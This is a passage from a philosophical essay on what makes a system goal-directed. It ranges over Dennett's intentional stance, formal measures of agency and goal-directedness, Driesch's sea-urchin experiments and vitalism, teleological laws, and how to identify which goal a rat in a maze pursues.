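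The organisational account explains why a failing heart is bad for a tadpole, but not why the tadpole should grow legs and lose its tail, since it can already keep itself alive. Self-maintenance does not always identify the correct form either, since flatworms that regrow with two heads after experimenters alter their bioelectric state can also maintain themselves. A defender could say that the tadpole maintains a whole life cycle rather than its present form, but would then have to explain what determines which changes belong to that cycle, which was the original question.

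Finally, suppose a woman goes on hunger strike to get a prisoner released. She refuses food for weeks and sends away the doctor who offers her a drip. When the authorities stop her from seeing journalists, she smuggles out letters. Her behaviour is plainly goal-directed, even though it is killing her.

Field theorists can account for goals that harm whoever pursues them, since a field can guide something to its destruction, as a lamp does a moth. Babcock and McShea treat intentions as fields that surround conscious thought and bring it back when it wanders. A man who wants bread may spend twenty minutes on the phone with a friend, but he returns to thinking about bread when he hangs up. They suggest that the brain processes behind intentions are physically larger than those behind thought and envelop them. Babcock and McShea acknowledge that neuroscientists know little about this, yet they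 place the burden of proof on anyone who disagrees. If the processes are not arranged this way, an intention would be an inner state that guides the person, much as on the representational view.

Barandiaran and Rama hold that behaviour maintains a web of habits and an identity, and the strike may preserve the woman's identity as a campaigner. They therefore don't have to call it a malfunction, as an organisational theorist would if all goals served the survival of the body. Their account is less convincing for a man who gives up the friends, work and habits that made him who he was in order to become a different person. We could say that he is maintaining some deeper identity, but if every end maintains some identity, the claim no longer excludes anything.

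It is also hard to find one kind of value that covers all these cases. If a goal has to benefit the system, the hunger striker has no goal, at least if benefit is measured by her health. If a goal only has to seem good to the system, the embryo and the platelets have no goals, because nothing seems good or bad to them.

Research on zebra finches suggests another possible source of a standard of success. According to Hill and colleagues, a young male practises his song thousands of times, and certain dopamine-releasing cells in his brain are more active the closer an attempt sounds to his father's song. An attempt can therefore go better or worse even if it brings no outside reward and doesn't help him survive that day. This inner standard fits the hunger striker better than self-maintenance does. But the finch presumably needs a memory of his father's song to compare his attempts with, and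 that memory would be a goal representation.

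## Goals as the best description an observer can give

In *True Believers* (1981), the philosopher Daniel Dennett imagined Martians who could predict everything on Earth by calculating how its particles would move. When a stockbroker phones in an order for 500 shares in General Motors, they can predict exactly how his fingers will move as he dials and how his vocal cords will vibrate. But he could have dialled with the other hand or worded the order differently, or a colleague could have placed it, and the market would have reacted in the same way. Dennett argued that if the Martians did not see this, they would miss a real pattern, even though they had predicted the motion of every particle correctly.

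He also imagined a contest between a Martian and a human, who both listen as a woman answers the telephone. She asks her husband whether he is bringing his boss home to dinner, and tells him to pick up some wine. The human predicts that within the hour a car will stop outside and two people will get out, one of them with a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction after an immense calculation, and can't understand how the human managed it with so little information. The human doesn't know which streets the car will take, and only assumes that the husband will do whatever gets him home with the wine.

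When we take what Dennett called the intentional stance, we work out what a system wants and believes, and predict that it will do what makes sense given those wants and beliefs. When we take the physical stance, we predict from the laws of physics and what a thing is made of. When we take the design stance, we predict from a thing's design, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at seven. In Dennett's view, a system has goals if we can reliably predict what it does by taking the intentional stance, and there is no further fact about whether the goals are genuine. An embryo and a hunger striker could therefore both have goals even if their internal mechanisms had nothing in common.

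Goals can still be real on this account. In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett held that a pattern in data is real if the data can be described more efficiently than by listing every point, even if no one ever finds that description. The Martians don't need the shorter description, but they could still discover which changes to the broker's movements would leave the order the same, and the answer would be the same for any observer.

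The stock order alone does not show that the broker has a goal. Rain can also fill a bucket in countless ways, and rain has no goal. An observer who takes the intentional stance can also predict what would happen if the usual means failed. If the telephone line is dead, the broker will probably find another one.

### Goals projected onto nature

Okasha suggests a less flattering reason why we so easily describe things in terms of goals. Many psychological studies indicate that people have an inborn tendency, visible from an early age, to see purposes where there are none and to prefer explanations by purpose to those by mechanism. Scientists and philosophers may well share this tendency. Perhaps a firefly's mating display, a tadpole's metamorphosis and an immune system's production of T cells belong together only because each strikes us as aiming at something, in which case we would be projecting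 goals onto nature rather than discovering them there.

One version of this view treats talk of goals as a bias that science should drop. Another treats it as useful but not literally true. This second version resembles Dennett's position, except that Dennett denied there is a sharp line between really having a goal and behaving as if one had it. Okasha thinks Dennett may be right about the line, but points out that a blurred boundary can still have clear cases on both sides. The *Portia* spider, whose detours only look planned, is a clear case of mistaken projection. Dennett could agree, because the spider's simple rule predicts its movements better than a plan would.

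The psychological evidence is weaker than it first appears, because people can see goals where there are none and still be right about others, just as they see faces both in clouds and on people. We should still check whether assuming a goal helps us predict anything, rather than trust it merely because it seems obvious.

Okasha himself finds a real pattern behind one use of such language. Evolutionary biologists often describe an organism as an agent trying to reproduce, as when they say that female rats kill malformed offspring because they know the offspring won't survive. He argues that this works only if the organism has unity of purpose, meaning that its traits evolved because they contribute to a single end. Not all organisms fully have this unity. Some male fruit flies of the species *Drosophila pseudoobscura* carry a variant X chromosome that stops them producing sperm with a Y chromosome.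 This leaves them with far fewer viable sperm, which is bad for the fly but good for the variant chromosome. An ant infected with a liver fluke forages like other ants, but every evening it climbs a blade of grass and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep may eat it, allowing the fluke to complete its life cycle. A biologist who treated this ant as an agent with one goal would misunderstand it. If biologists were only projecting goals onto organisms, the description should work as well for the infected ant as for a healthy one.

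### Agents and devices

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turned the choice between the physical and intentional stances into a calculation. They describe a device by a rule that gives its action after any history of inputs, and an agent by what it is trying to maximise, from which they work out its actions.

They illustrate the difference with three of Dennett's examples. A falling stone is easier to predict as a device, because wanting to reach the ground would not explain its parabolic path. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "switch on the heating when it is cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. Their game-playing computer is the part of DeepMind's AlphaGo that can choose good moves without searching ahead. It is simpler to describe as an agent that wants to win at Go than as a device, which would take a huge list of apparently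 arbitrary numbers.

The calculation starts by giving the two kinds of description equal probability. If *A* is the probability that the agent descriptions together assign to the observed behaviour, and *D* is the probability that the device descriptions assign to it, Bayes's rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = *A*/(*A* + *D*)

Orseau and colleagues applied this to a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In each agent description, the triangle is heading for one of the balloons but makes mistakes at an unknown rate. A device description specifies how the triangle moves given its last move and what is in the next cell. There are 4 possible last moves and 6 kinds of cell, which gives 24 situations with 4 possible moves in each.

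Suppose the triangle is already moving right and goes straight to a red balloon ten cells away in the same row. Under the basic formulas, the hypothesis that it wants the red balloon has a weight of 1/4. If that hypothesis is true, the probability of ten correct moves out of ten is 1/11, because the rate of mistakes could have been anything. *A* is therefore at least 1/44. Under the device descriptions, the probability of going straight on at nine empty cells in a row is 1/220 and the probability of then moving onto the balloon is 1/4, so *D* is 1/880. The probability that the triangle is an agent is therefore at least 20/21, about 95 per cent.

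If the triangle instead makes one 40-move lap around the walls of an open room, with the balloons near the middle, the device descriptions are favoured by a factor of more than a trillion, which is sensible. The 95 per cent figure is not sensible, because a ball that happened to roll into the red balloon would get the same score. The figure is so high because the observer considered only four goals, while the device descriptions had to cover every possible response in each situation. If we gave a tenth of the weight among devices to the simple rule "keep going", the probability of an agent would fall to about 18 per cent.

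Orseau and colleagues accept that the result depends on the observer. One principled way to set the weights is to halve a description's weight for every extra bit in the program needed to state it. But they find that also penalising slow computations could put devices at such a disadvantage that everything looks like an agent. They suggest doubling the penalty on the length of the agent's goal, which may work, but the need for this change shows how much the result depends on the weights.

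### A goal for every behaviour

The observer has even more freedom if the system's supposed beliefs can be false. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, consider an observer who knows how a system would respond to any sequence of inputs. The observer can explain these responses mechanistically, by internal states, or by goals and beliefs. The second kind of description specifies an environment the system supposedly believes it is in and an event that counts as success there. It fits if the system's behaviour gives it the best possible chance of succeeding at least once in that environment, which may be nothing like the real one.

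McGregor and colleagues show that every system can be described as acting optimally towards some goal. This description can be trivial, as when success does not depend on what the system does and all its possible behaviours are equally good. We might therefore require a goal for which the system's actual behaviour is the only optimal one. They prove that the systems that meet this requirement are exactly the deterministic ones, which always respond in the same way to the same history.

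Any deterministic system can be described as uniquely optimal, because we can imagine a world in which its first departure from what it actually does would ruin its chances forever. A rock, for example, can be described as believing that it must stay exactly where it is. A system that chooses left or right at random can't be uniquely optimal, because if a mixture of the two is best, then always going left and always going right must be just as good.

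McGregor and colleagues present this as a challenge to Orseau and colleagues' approach. In the sequel, *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) give the full proofs and question whether behaviour could distinguish agents from non-agents even in principle.

The theorem is less damaging to Dennett's view than it sounds. He asked for descriptions that help us to predict, and nobody could write down the rock's imaginary world without already knowing everything the rock would do. Orseau and colleagues' weights would also count against such a description, since it has to spell out the whole behaviour. McGregor and colleagues admit that their framework cannot determine which descriptions are better, and they doubt that anyone would find this sort of belief useful for explaining a real agent. Their theorem shows that fitting the behaviour is far too easy to be a sufficient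 test of a description.

They also show how an observer can mix up a system's beliefs and goals. Suppose a system needs to succeed at least once, and has a 90 per cent chance of doing so on its first step. If it succeeds, it enters environment X, where action A would bring a second success. If it fails, it enters environment Y, where action B would bring its first. It cannot tell which environment it is in. The best action is B, because it raises the chance of at least one success from 90 to 100 per cent, while a second success adds nothing. An observer who saw only this choice might conclude that the system was sure it was in Y, when it should think X nine times more likely.

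Limits on a system can change what a goal specifies. In a simple version of the absent-minded driver puzzle, a man wants to take the second of two identical exits but can't remember whether he has already passed the first. If he always turns off, he takes the first exit, and if he never does, he misses both. Turning off at random, with a one-in-two chance at each exit, gives him a one-in-four chance of taking the second, which is the best a driver without memory can do. McGregor and colleagues use a puzzle of this type to show that random behaviour can be uniquely optimal among systems with no memory. They suspect that limits of this kind may help explain why some descriptions of a system are more natural than others.

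### Scoring how well a goal predicts

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, proposed a score for how much better than chance a goal predicts behaviour. In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves one way or the other. The observer calculates the score in four steps:

1. She chooses a goal, in the form of a utility function that assigns a value to each outcome, such as 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
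2. For each average utility the mouse could achieve, she finds the policy that achieves it while otherwise being as random as possible. This avoids assuming anything about the mouse except its goal and how good it is at reaching it.
3. She picks the policy that best predicts what the mouse actually does. She measures accuracy by the average natural logarithm of the probability that the policy gave to the mouse's actual move.
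4. She subtracts the accuracy of a prediction that gives every move the same probability.

MacDermott and colleagues call the result maximum-entropy goal-directedness, because entropy is a measure of randomness. In a single choice, the policies in the second step give each action a probability proportional to e^(*βu*), where *u* is the action's expected utility and *β* is how strongly the mouse favours better actions. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 90 per cent of the time, the best prediction has *β* = ln 3, or about 1.10. The two actions then have weights of 3 and 1/3, a ratio of nine to one.

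For a choice between two actions, where the system picks the better one with probability *p*, the score is

*p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*) + ln 2

With *p* = 0.9, this is −0.095 − 0.230 + 0.693, or about 0.37 nats. The nat is the unit of information when we use natural logarithms, and one bit is about 0.69 nats.

| How often the system picks the better action | Score in nats |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
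| 80% | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.37 |
| 100% | 0.69 |

The score measures the evidence that a mouse's choices are not random. Over ten independent choices, a mouse that chooses the cheese 90 per cent of the time typically provides evidence of about 40 to 1 that it favours the cheese rather than choosing at random. A mouse that always chooses the cheese provides evidence of 1,024 to 1. A mouse that avoids the cheese 90 per cent of the time gets the same score, 0.37, as one that chooses it 90 per cent of the time, because its results are just as unlikely to happen by chance. If nothing a mouse does affects whether it gets the cheese, its score for that goal is zero.

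The score is lower for general targets, even when the system never fails. Suppose a rat can choose between four doors. If only one leads to food and the rat always picks it, the score is ln 4, or 1.39. If two lead to food and the rat always uses the same one, the hypothesis that it wants food gives each of those doors a probability of one half, and the score drops to 0.69. If all four lead to food, the score is zero. MacDermott and colleagues explain that doing well at an easy task is weaker evidence of optimisation. That is reasonable, but a rat that can get food from any door may be just as determined to eat as one that can get it from only one. The hypothesis that the rat wants what is behind its favourite door would still score 1.39, so the measure can give a higher score to a narrower goal than the rat actually has.

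The observer's choice of variables also matters. If the possible goals include goals about the system's own actions, every deterministic system can get the maximum score, for much the same reason as the rock did. MacDermott and colleagues therefore let the observer leave the system's actions out of the possible goals. But if she records only cheese and the mouse is looking for water, the score may be misleadingly low. They conclude that a low score indicates a lack of evidence for a goal and doesn't prove that there is none.

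They suggest that changing the environment might separate true goals from ones that fit by coincidence. The causal test by Kenton and colleagues takes this approach, and we can read it as either an alternative to the intentional stance or an elaboration of it.

### The case for dependence on the observer

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that we can measure a system's agency only relative to a reference frame, by which they mean a set of prior choices about how to describe it. They start from four conditions for agency, and argue that each of them involves such a choice:

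- An agent has a boundary. If a woman is feeling her way with a stick, we could count the stick as part of her or as part of her surroundings.
- An agent is the source of its own actions. A bird flaps its wings, whereas a wrecking ball knocks over a wall. But whether a causal model identifies something as an agent can depend on which variables we include.
- An agent has a goal. A broken thermostat that always gives the setting 20°C could have the goal of giving that setting, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. To dismiss such goals as meaningless, we need a further principle, such as simplicity or usefulness.
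- An agent adapts. If a system always gives the same response to the same input, we could call it adaptive because its response varies with the input, or not adaptive because the rule stays the same.

Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary. They offer a philosophical argument, not a formal proof, and leave open how to choose a frame.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They say that a score like MacDermott and colleagues' describes only how well a formal model fits a system. In one of their examples, a grid contains no cheese, so a mouse looking for cheese can't be distinguished from one wandering at random, and both would score zero. This is a serious problem if the score is supposed to measure the mouse's goal-directedness, because the first mouse would run to the cheese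 if someone put some there. It is less serious if the score measures only the evidence available in that grid.

In another example, two mice can observe each other. The best move for one may depend on what the other will do, so the observer has to assume that they are cooperating or competing, and the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable as the number of possible decisions grows. This difficulty is a good reason to doubt that the measure will work outside simple cases, but it doesn't show that the result depends on who calculates it.

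Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that looking inside a system would settle whether it is goal-directed. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) proposes training classifiers to recognise goal-directedness, in some cases from a network's internal activity. Rajcic and Søgaard object that goals are multiply realisable, so there may be no common internal sign for a classifier to find.

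To test this, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks. Both tasks involved sorting points into two classes that a linear boundary could separate, but the points came from different distributions. They then tested whether a linear or a non-linear classifier could identify each network's task from its raw weights. Neither did better than chance. They take this to show that the networks do not encode their goals directly.

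That conclusion is too strong. A network's weights determine how it sorts any point, so if the two tasks required different answers for the same points, the difference must have been in the weights. The classifiers failed to find it, and Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that this could be due to the kind of classifier they used. Their classifiers also examined weights, whereas Xu and Rivera's classifiers for language models used internal activity. Sorting points is also a poor example of pursuing a goal, since the networks had no obstacles to get around and no choice of means.

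### Why a frame need not be arbitrary

If a passenger walks towards the front of a train at 5 kilometres an hour while the train travels at 100, she is moving at 5 relative to the train and 105 relative to the ground. Her speed depends on the frame, but once we have chosen a frame there is only one right answer. Someone who thinks goals are objective can say the same about the mouse. Anyone, including the Martians, who uses the same variables, utility function and method will give it a score of 0.37.

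One weakness of the comparison is that physicists can convert a speed from one frame to another, but nobody has a general rule for converting judgements about agency. Abel and colleagues have not yet defined their frames mathematically. The objectivist therefore also needs a reason to prefer some frames to others.

We can choose between descriptions of a system by how well they predict its behaviour in new cases. Saying that the broken thermostat's goal is to give the setting 20°C adds nothing to saying that it always gives that setting. If its goal were to keep the room at 20°C, it should respond when someone opens a window, and it doesn't. Similarly, a rock described as trying to convince people that it is a rock would do nothing different if they began to doubt it. Abel and colleagues mention predictive power as a possible basis for choosing a frame, and if that principle is sound, the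 choice is not arbitrary.

The objectivist can also look for conclusions that hold in every reasonable frame. Whether or not we count the stick as part of the woman, she is trying to find the door, and she will feel her way around a chair in her path. Moving the boundary changes what counts as her action but not what we expect to happen.

Some disagreements will remain. Two observers who gave the rule "keep going" different weights could watch the triangle move in a straight line and assign probabilities of 95 and 18 per cent to its being an agent. They could narrow the gap by moving the red balloon to see whether the triangle follows it. If it follows every time, "keep going" is no longer a serious candidate. But an observer who allows more complicated devices could still call the triangle a device that contains a procedure for finding the shortest route to the red balloon. No further behaviour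 would refute her, because her description makes the same predictions as describing the triangle as wanting the balloon. An objectivist could reply that she has described the triangle's goal without using the word "goal".

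## Laws that fix the end and leave the means open

On most of the views discussed so far, a rat's parts and surroundings could explain every step it takes towards its food. But a few writers have considered whether some things may be directed at an end as a basic fact of nature, with no mechanism that produces this. The German embryologist Hans Driesch thought he had proved this for sea urchins.

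### Driesch's small whole larvae

In 1888 Wilhelm Roux killed one cell of a two-celled frog embryo with a hot needle, and the other cell grew into half an embryo. He concluded that each cell's fate was already settled, like a tile's place in a mosaic. In *The Potency of the First Two Cleavage Cells in Echinoderm Development*, Kearl describes how Driesch set out to confirm this with sea urchins in 1891. Driesch put about a hundred two-celled embryos in a little sea water and shook them for about five minutes. Each batch yielded only about ten separate cells, so he repeated the procedure until he had about fifty.

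Thirty cells survived the first few divisions. As Roux would have predicted, each divided as if its partner were still there, forming half of a normal embryo with one side open. But that evening the open edge began to curl inwards, and by the next morning the half-embryo had become a small, complete ball of swimming cells. The balls developed into whole but smaller than usual larvae. In 1910 J. F. McClendon got the same result with frogs by separating the cells instead of killing one, so Roux's half-embryos were probably due to the dead cell still attached to them.

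Driesch also pressed sea-urchin eggs flat between glass plates, which moved the dividing nuclei out of their normal arrangement, but the eggs still developed normally. In 1895 he cut older embryos, which already had an outer layer and a simple gut, in half across the middle. *On the Heuristic Value of Hans Driesch's Vitalism* (Bolduc, 2023) reports that each half restored what was missing and formed a smaller gut with its three sections in the usual proportions.

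### Why Driesch thought no machine could do this

In 1894, before he became a vitalist, Driesch proposed a mechanical model in which cells responded to signals from particular points in the embryo, such as its poles. The embryo halves he cut in 1895 each lacked a pole but still developed properly. Bolduc argues that Driesch became a vitalist because his model had failed.

He wrote the fate of a cell, *X*, as

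*X* = *f*(*l*, *s*, *E*)

Here *l* is the cell's position, *s* is the size of the piece of embryo it belongs to, and *E* is whatever else makes the piece develop into a typical larva. He then asked whether *E* could be a machine, meaning any arrangement of physical and chemical parts that has a typical effect.

If a machine were responsible for development, every piece of the embryo that can form a whole larva would have to contain the whole machine, and these pieces overlap. Suppose an embryo is a row of 12 cells, and any six neighbouring cells can form a larva. Cell 6 is at the right-hand end of the piece made of cells 1 to 6, at the left-hand end of the piece made of cells 6 to 11, and inside four others. It would have to be a different part of a different machine in each case. Driesch thought it absurd that a machine could be the same in all its parts, or keep working after losing some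 of them.

He concluded that *E* was not physical and called it entelechy, a word he took from Aristotle. In his account, entelechy was not located in space, and it guided development by suspending some of the chemical reactions that could otherwise have occurred.

### A machine that is the same in all its parts

Driesch's argument works only against machines whose parts have fixed jobs. Bolduc explains that Driesch counted something as a machine only if each part changes regardless of the others and the total effect is the sum of their separate effects. This definition rules out regulation, in which the parts adjust to one another, before the argument begins.

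In 1969 the biologist Lewis Wolpert described a simpler version of Driesch's puzzle. A row of cells has to form a French flag, with equal blue, white and red sections, no matter how many cells there are or which ones someone removes. One solution is for every cell to follow the same rules for setting the level of a chemical inside it. A cell with no neighbour on its left sets its level to 1, a cell with no neighbour on its right sets its level to 0, and every other cell moves to the average of its two neighbours. Once the levels settle, cells above 2/3 turn blue, cells below 1/3 turn red and the rest turn white.

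Here is what happens to some cells in a row of 12 if an experimenter cuts the row between cells 6 and 7.

| Cell | Level before the cut | Colour | Level after the cut | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | Blue | 1.00 | Blue |
| 3 | 0.82 | Blue | 0.60 | White |
| 5 | 0.64 | White | 0.20 | Red |
| 7 | 0.45 | White | 1.00 | Blue |
| 9 | 0.27 | Red | 0.60 | White |
| 11 | 0.09 | Red | 0.20 | Red |

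The whole row has four cells of each colour, and each half has two of each. Every cell follows the same rules, so the machine is the same in all its parts, and it still works after the cut because a cell's level depends on its neighbours. The cells must be able to change colour and to tell left from right. Driesch could hardly have objected to the second requirement. As the textbook *Experimental Embryology* (1909) explains, he thought the egg was made of particles that all pointed the same way and could realign after a disturbance.

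Real embryos are far more complicated, but one possible machine refutes the claim that no machine is possible. Muller (1996), in *From the Aristotelian soul to genetic and epigenetic information*, replies similarly that every cell carries all the genetic information and that interactions between cells specify each cell's position. Muller adds that Driesch underestimated future engineers, who have since designed self-replicating machines, at least on paper.

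Driesch also exaggerated how interchangeable the cells are. The zoologist Charles Child objected in 1908 that isolated pieces often keep differences from their earlier development. He added that only pieces of a certain size form a whole, and that its proportions are roughly right rather than exact. Driesch himself found that when he cut the hollow ball of cells near its equator, the upper half usually stopped developing.

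Even if no machine could do what the embryo does, it would not follow that an entelechy does it. In *Mechanism and Its Alternatives*, Broad (1925) asked how far the differences between living and non-living things are ultimate and irreducible. He considered emergent theories as well as mechanistic ones. On an emergent theory, an embryo could consist entirely of ordinary matter, but matter arranged in that way would obey a further law that doesn't follow from the laws governing its parts. Driesch never supplied such a law, and the philosopher Rudolf Carnap complained that entelechy gave biologists no new laws and so no new predictions.

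### A rock that seeks the centre of the Earth

In *What Would Teleological Causation Be?* (2006), the philosophers John Hawthorne and Daniel Nolan tried to work out what a law that mentions an end would be like. Their main example, which Kodaj discusses, is a rock whose natural place is the centre of the Earth, as in Aristotle's physics.

Under a first version of the law, the rock always takes a path that gets it to the centre at least as fast as any other path open to it. If we drop it down a well with a bucket partway down, it should then swerve around the bucket to avoid getting stuck. Rocks do not do this, so Hawthorne and Nolan proposed a more careful condition. At any moment, the rock continues along a path on which, for at least some period afterwards, however short, it moves towards its end faster than on any alternative path. Falling straight down is faster at first than moving sideways,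 so the rock falls into the bucket.

The path is therefore locally optimal, meaning it is best for the next moment but not necessarily for the whole journey. This change makes the law more realistic but loses what made the first version interesting. A rock that swerved around buckets would be like Romeo going over the wall, but a rock that sits in a bucket is like James's iron filings pressed against the card. An ordinary downward force would also make the rock fall into the bucket, so it is unclear what mentioning the end adds. Real rocks do not obey even the revised law, as Kodaj points out, since a stone released on the International Space Station does not head for the centre of the Earth.

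### The Moon Stone

Kodaj's main objection is that local optimality is the wrong definition of goal-directedness, and he invents the Moon Stone to show this. Every five seconds, the stone jumps instantaneously towards the Moon, covering 99.9 per cent of the remaining distance if it is more than a kilometre from the Moon's surface and all of the distance otherwise. Between jumps, it obeys Hawthorne and Nolan's law and falls towards the centre of the Earth.

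If we release it on Earth, about 376,000 kilometres from the Moon's surface, the first jump leaves it about 376 kilometres away and the second about 376 metres away. The third jump takes it to the Moon, fifteen seconds after we let go. If it had a goal at all, the goal was obviously to reach the Moon. But on Hawthorne and Nolan's definition its goal was the centre of the Earth, because it spent those fifteen seconds falling towards the Earth, apart from three instantaneous jumps.

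Someone could amend the definition to require that the stone's speed towards its end be well defined throughout the journey. Its speed is undefined during an instantaneous jump, so the Moon Stone would then have no goal instead of the wrong one, which Kodaj thinks is also wrong. A reviewer objected that no stone could move like this. Kodaj replied that a definition of goal-directedness should hold for any possible thing, including things that would violate our laws of nature.

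James's frog is an alternative for readers who distrust such examples. To escape from under the inverted jar, the frog has to swim down, away from the air. Staying where it is would be better for the next moment, so its path is not locally optimal. Any detour that begins by moving away from the target raises the same problem.

Kodaj also objects that many ends are not places. If King Louis wants to conquer Prussia, delaying his campaign might bring a more decisive victory, and he is still pursuing his goal while he waits. A foetus does not become a healthy baby by developing as fast as possible. Speed would be the wrong standard even if we replaced distance in space with some measure of how far a foetus is from being a baby.

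### A disposition with nothing underneath

Kodaj defines spooky teleology as a plastic and persistent disposition that does not reduce to a thing's parts or to other things. This definition does not require the path to the goal to be optimal. For example, a general who wins a battle but loses more soldiers than the best general would have is still pursuing victory.

The second half of the definition excludes two kinds of case. If a rat finds its food because of how its nerves and muscles work, the disposition reduces to its parts. If a god arranged mindless mechanisms to produce a certain result, the directedness would come from outside them. The first half is also needed, because irreducibility alone is not enough. Koons has argued that every causal power is directed at its effect, but Kodaj replies that an electron does not strive to repel other electrons and has no better or worse ways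 of doing so.

A plastic and persistent disposition involves many more specific ones. A sea-urchin embryo, for example, is disposed to become a larva if left alone, if someone removes half of it at the two-cell stage, if someone squashes it between glass plates, and so on. If all the cells follow rules like those for the flag, the rules explain why these dispositions go together. Kodaj considers the extreme case, in which the general disposition does not reduce to anything, even to other properties of the same organism. The starting points and obstacles are then miscellaneous, with no mechanism behind them, and the specific dispositions have in common only that they lead to a larva.

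Kodaj concludes that in this case the goal makes the disposition the one it is. Any full explanation of the embryo's activities would have to mention the larva, and in this sense the goal is the basis of the activities that serve it. This does not require the future to cause the present.

This would give the goal a more fundamental role than it has on any of the other accounts, but it would explain less. If we know the rules the cells follow, we can work out which injuries the embryo will survive. But if the disposition is basic, nothing explains why an embryo that can recover from being cut in half can also recover from being squashed. This isn't a decisive objection, since explanations have to stop somewhere and physicists also accept some laws as basic.

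### What would count as evidence

A basic law about ends could leave the means open, but something still has to settle what each cell does next. Suppose the ordinary laws of physics and chemistry settle it, given the state of the cells and their surroundings. They then also settle whether a larva forms, for every starting point and every injury. The disposition to form a larva would reduce to those facts, and the law about ends would have nothing left to do. (The goal might still be useful in explanations, but it would not be basic.)

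Evidence for an irreducible disposition would therefore have to show that the parts depart from their own laws in ways that favour the goal. If chemistry left some step to chance, for example, the outcome that leads to a larva would have to occur more often than chemistry predicts. Driesch accepted something like this. He compared entelechy to Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that sorts fast molecules from slow ones. Muller objects that the demon would have to use energy to measure the molecules' speeds, which Driesch had not realised. Driesch also did not detect any departure from chemistry in his embryos, but inferred that there must be one because he could not think of a mechanism.

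Evidence against such a disposition is easier to find, although no single result is conclusive. Muller reports that removing one lobe from the dividing egg of the mollusc *Dentalium* produces a larva without mesenchyme, one of its basic tissues. A defender of entelechy could say that the lobe is only a material the embryo needs, as a builder needs bricks. That reply would be harder to make if changing one part gave the embryo a new target, and harder still if someone built a system with the same flexibility out of parts we fully understand.

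Variation in means is not by itself evidence for or against irreducibility, because plasticity and persistence are patterns in behaviour, and irreducibility is a claim about what produces them. For example, a thermostat's heating times vary with the weather, and its sensor and switch fully explain why.

Mechanism substitution does not establish irreducibility either, because failing to find one mechanism behind all the routes to a goal does not show that some routes have no mechanism. The woman who walks to work by landmarks, and counts turnings in fog, has no single way of finding the office. But each method has its own mechanism in her brain, and presumably so does the switch between them. Both methods lead to the office because she learned them in order to get there, so her past, as well as her goal, connects them.

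Kodaj is more hopeful, suggesting that organisms, minds or societies may be strongly emergent, with properties that do not reduce to those of their parts. If they also behave in plastic and persistent ways, he says, spooky teleology is real. But his own definition requires the disposition to reach the goal to be irreducible, not just some other property of the same thing. A rat could have conscious experiences that do not reduce to anything physical, even if its nerves and muscles fully explained how it finds food.

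## Which goal a system has, and how general it is

A rat can enter a maze by any of four doors and always finds the pellet at the centre. Its behaviour would be goal-directed on nearly all the views described so far, but it is harder to say what the goal is. The rat could be after this particular pellet, food of any kind, calories, the centre of the maze, or survival, since eating keeps it alive. As long as the experimenter changes nothing, the rat gets all five each time, so its success doesn't show which one is the goal.

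Some of these candidates are more general versions of others, since a rat that wants food would accept many things besides this pellet. Others are stages in one chain of events: the rat gets to the centre, eats, absorbs the calories and survives. Asking for *the* goal assumes that the facts about the rat determine one stage and one level of generality. Philosophers have given several reasons to doubt this.

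### Outcomes that always come together

Israel Scheffler described what he called the difficulty of multiple goals. In Kodaj's version, the rat always touches the food with its snout before eating and always defecates afterwards, whichever door it came in by and whatever obstacles it met. If a goal is anything the rat has a plastic and persistent disposition to reach, then defecating is one of its goals.

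Kodaj answers that touching the food is part of eating it, so it can plausibly be part of the goal. Defecating is a separate event that an experimenter could prevent while still letting the rat eat.

Intervening is the right idea, but this intervention shows only that the two outcomes are distinct. The experimenter could find a day when the rat defecates without having eaten, and nobody would conclude that eating was the by-product. She needs to find out which outcome the rat pursues when it can't have both. Suppose a lamp at the centre always comes on as the rat arrives. She moves the lamp to one side arm and the food to another, and gives the rat time to learn the new arrangement. If it goes to the food and never looks for the lamp, the light was a by-product. A similar test might show that Kodaj concedes too much about the snout. If the rat stops searching once she has put food into its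 mouth, touching the food was only a step towards eating it.

Some things that accompany the rat's eating cannot be removed, such as its heartbeat and the food's tiny gravitational pull on it. Kodaj says we should disregard them because they are present in any situation the rat could survive. If we counted them, we would also have to say that a fragile wine glass is disposed to have its fragments attract each other. He admits that the exact solution is far from obvious, but argues that the problem is too general to count against his definition in particular.

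Neither of his examples is simply a background condition, though. The pellet's gravitational pull depends on what the rat does, because it gets stronger as the rat approaches. A lead weight in a side arm would pull harder than the pellet, and the rat would presumably ignore it, so we can at least rule out that the rat wants to be near heavy things. The heartbeat is harder to classify, because it continues through ten minutes in a maze whether or not the rat eats. Over a month it continues only if the rat eats, but then it is hardly a different candidate from survival.

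No experiment could separate the rat's eating food from its being gravitationally attracted by that food, because all food has mass. But two outcomes that always occur together can still have different effects. Garson notes that hearts make throbbing sounds as well as pumping blood, and that natural selection favoured hearts because of the pumping. The sounds made no difference to survival, except in the rare case where a doctor hears something wrong and saves the patient. Similarly, a food pellet's gravitational pull is far too weak to affect the rat's behaviour, so we have no reason to think that being attracted by the pellet is the rat's goal.

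### Setting the grain

Woodfield's trick of counting each displaced molecule as a new starting point can also be used to multiply routes. In the passage Kodaj quotes, Woodfield imagines a causal process as a straight line from start to end. If we describe the start more finely, the line becomes many lines that converge on the end, and if we describe the middle more finely, it becomes many routes between start and end. This works only because we keep describing the end coarsely.

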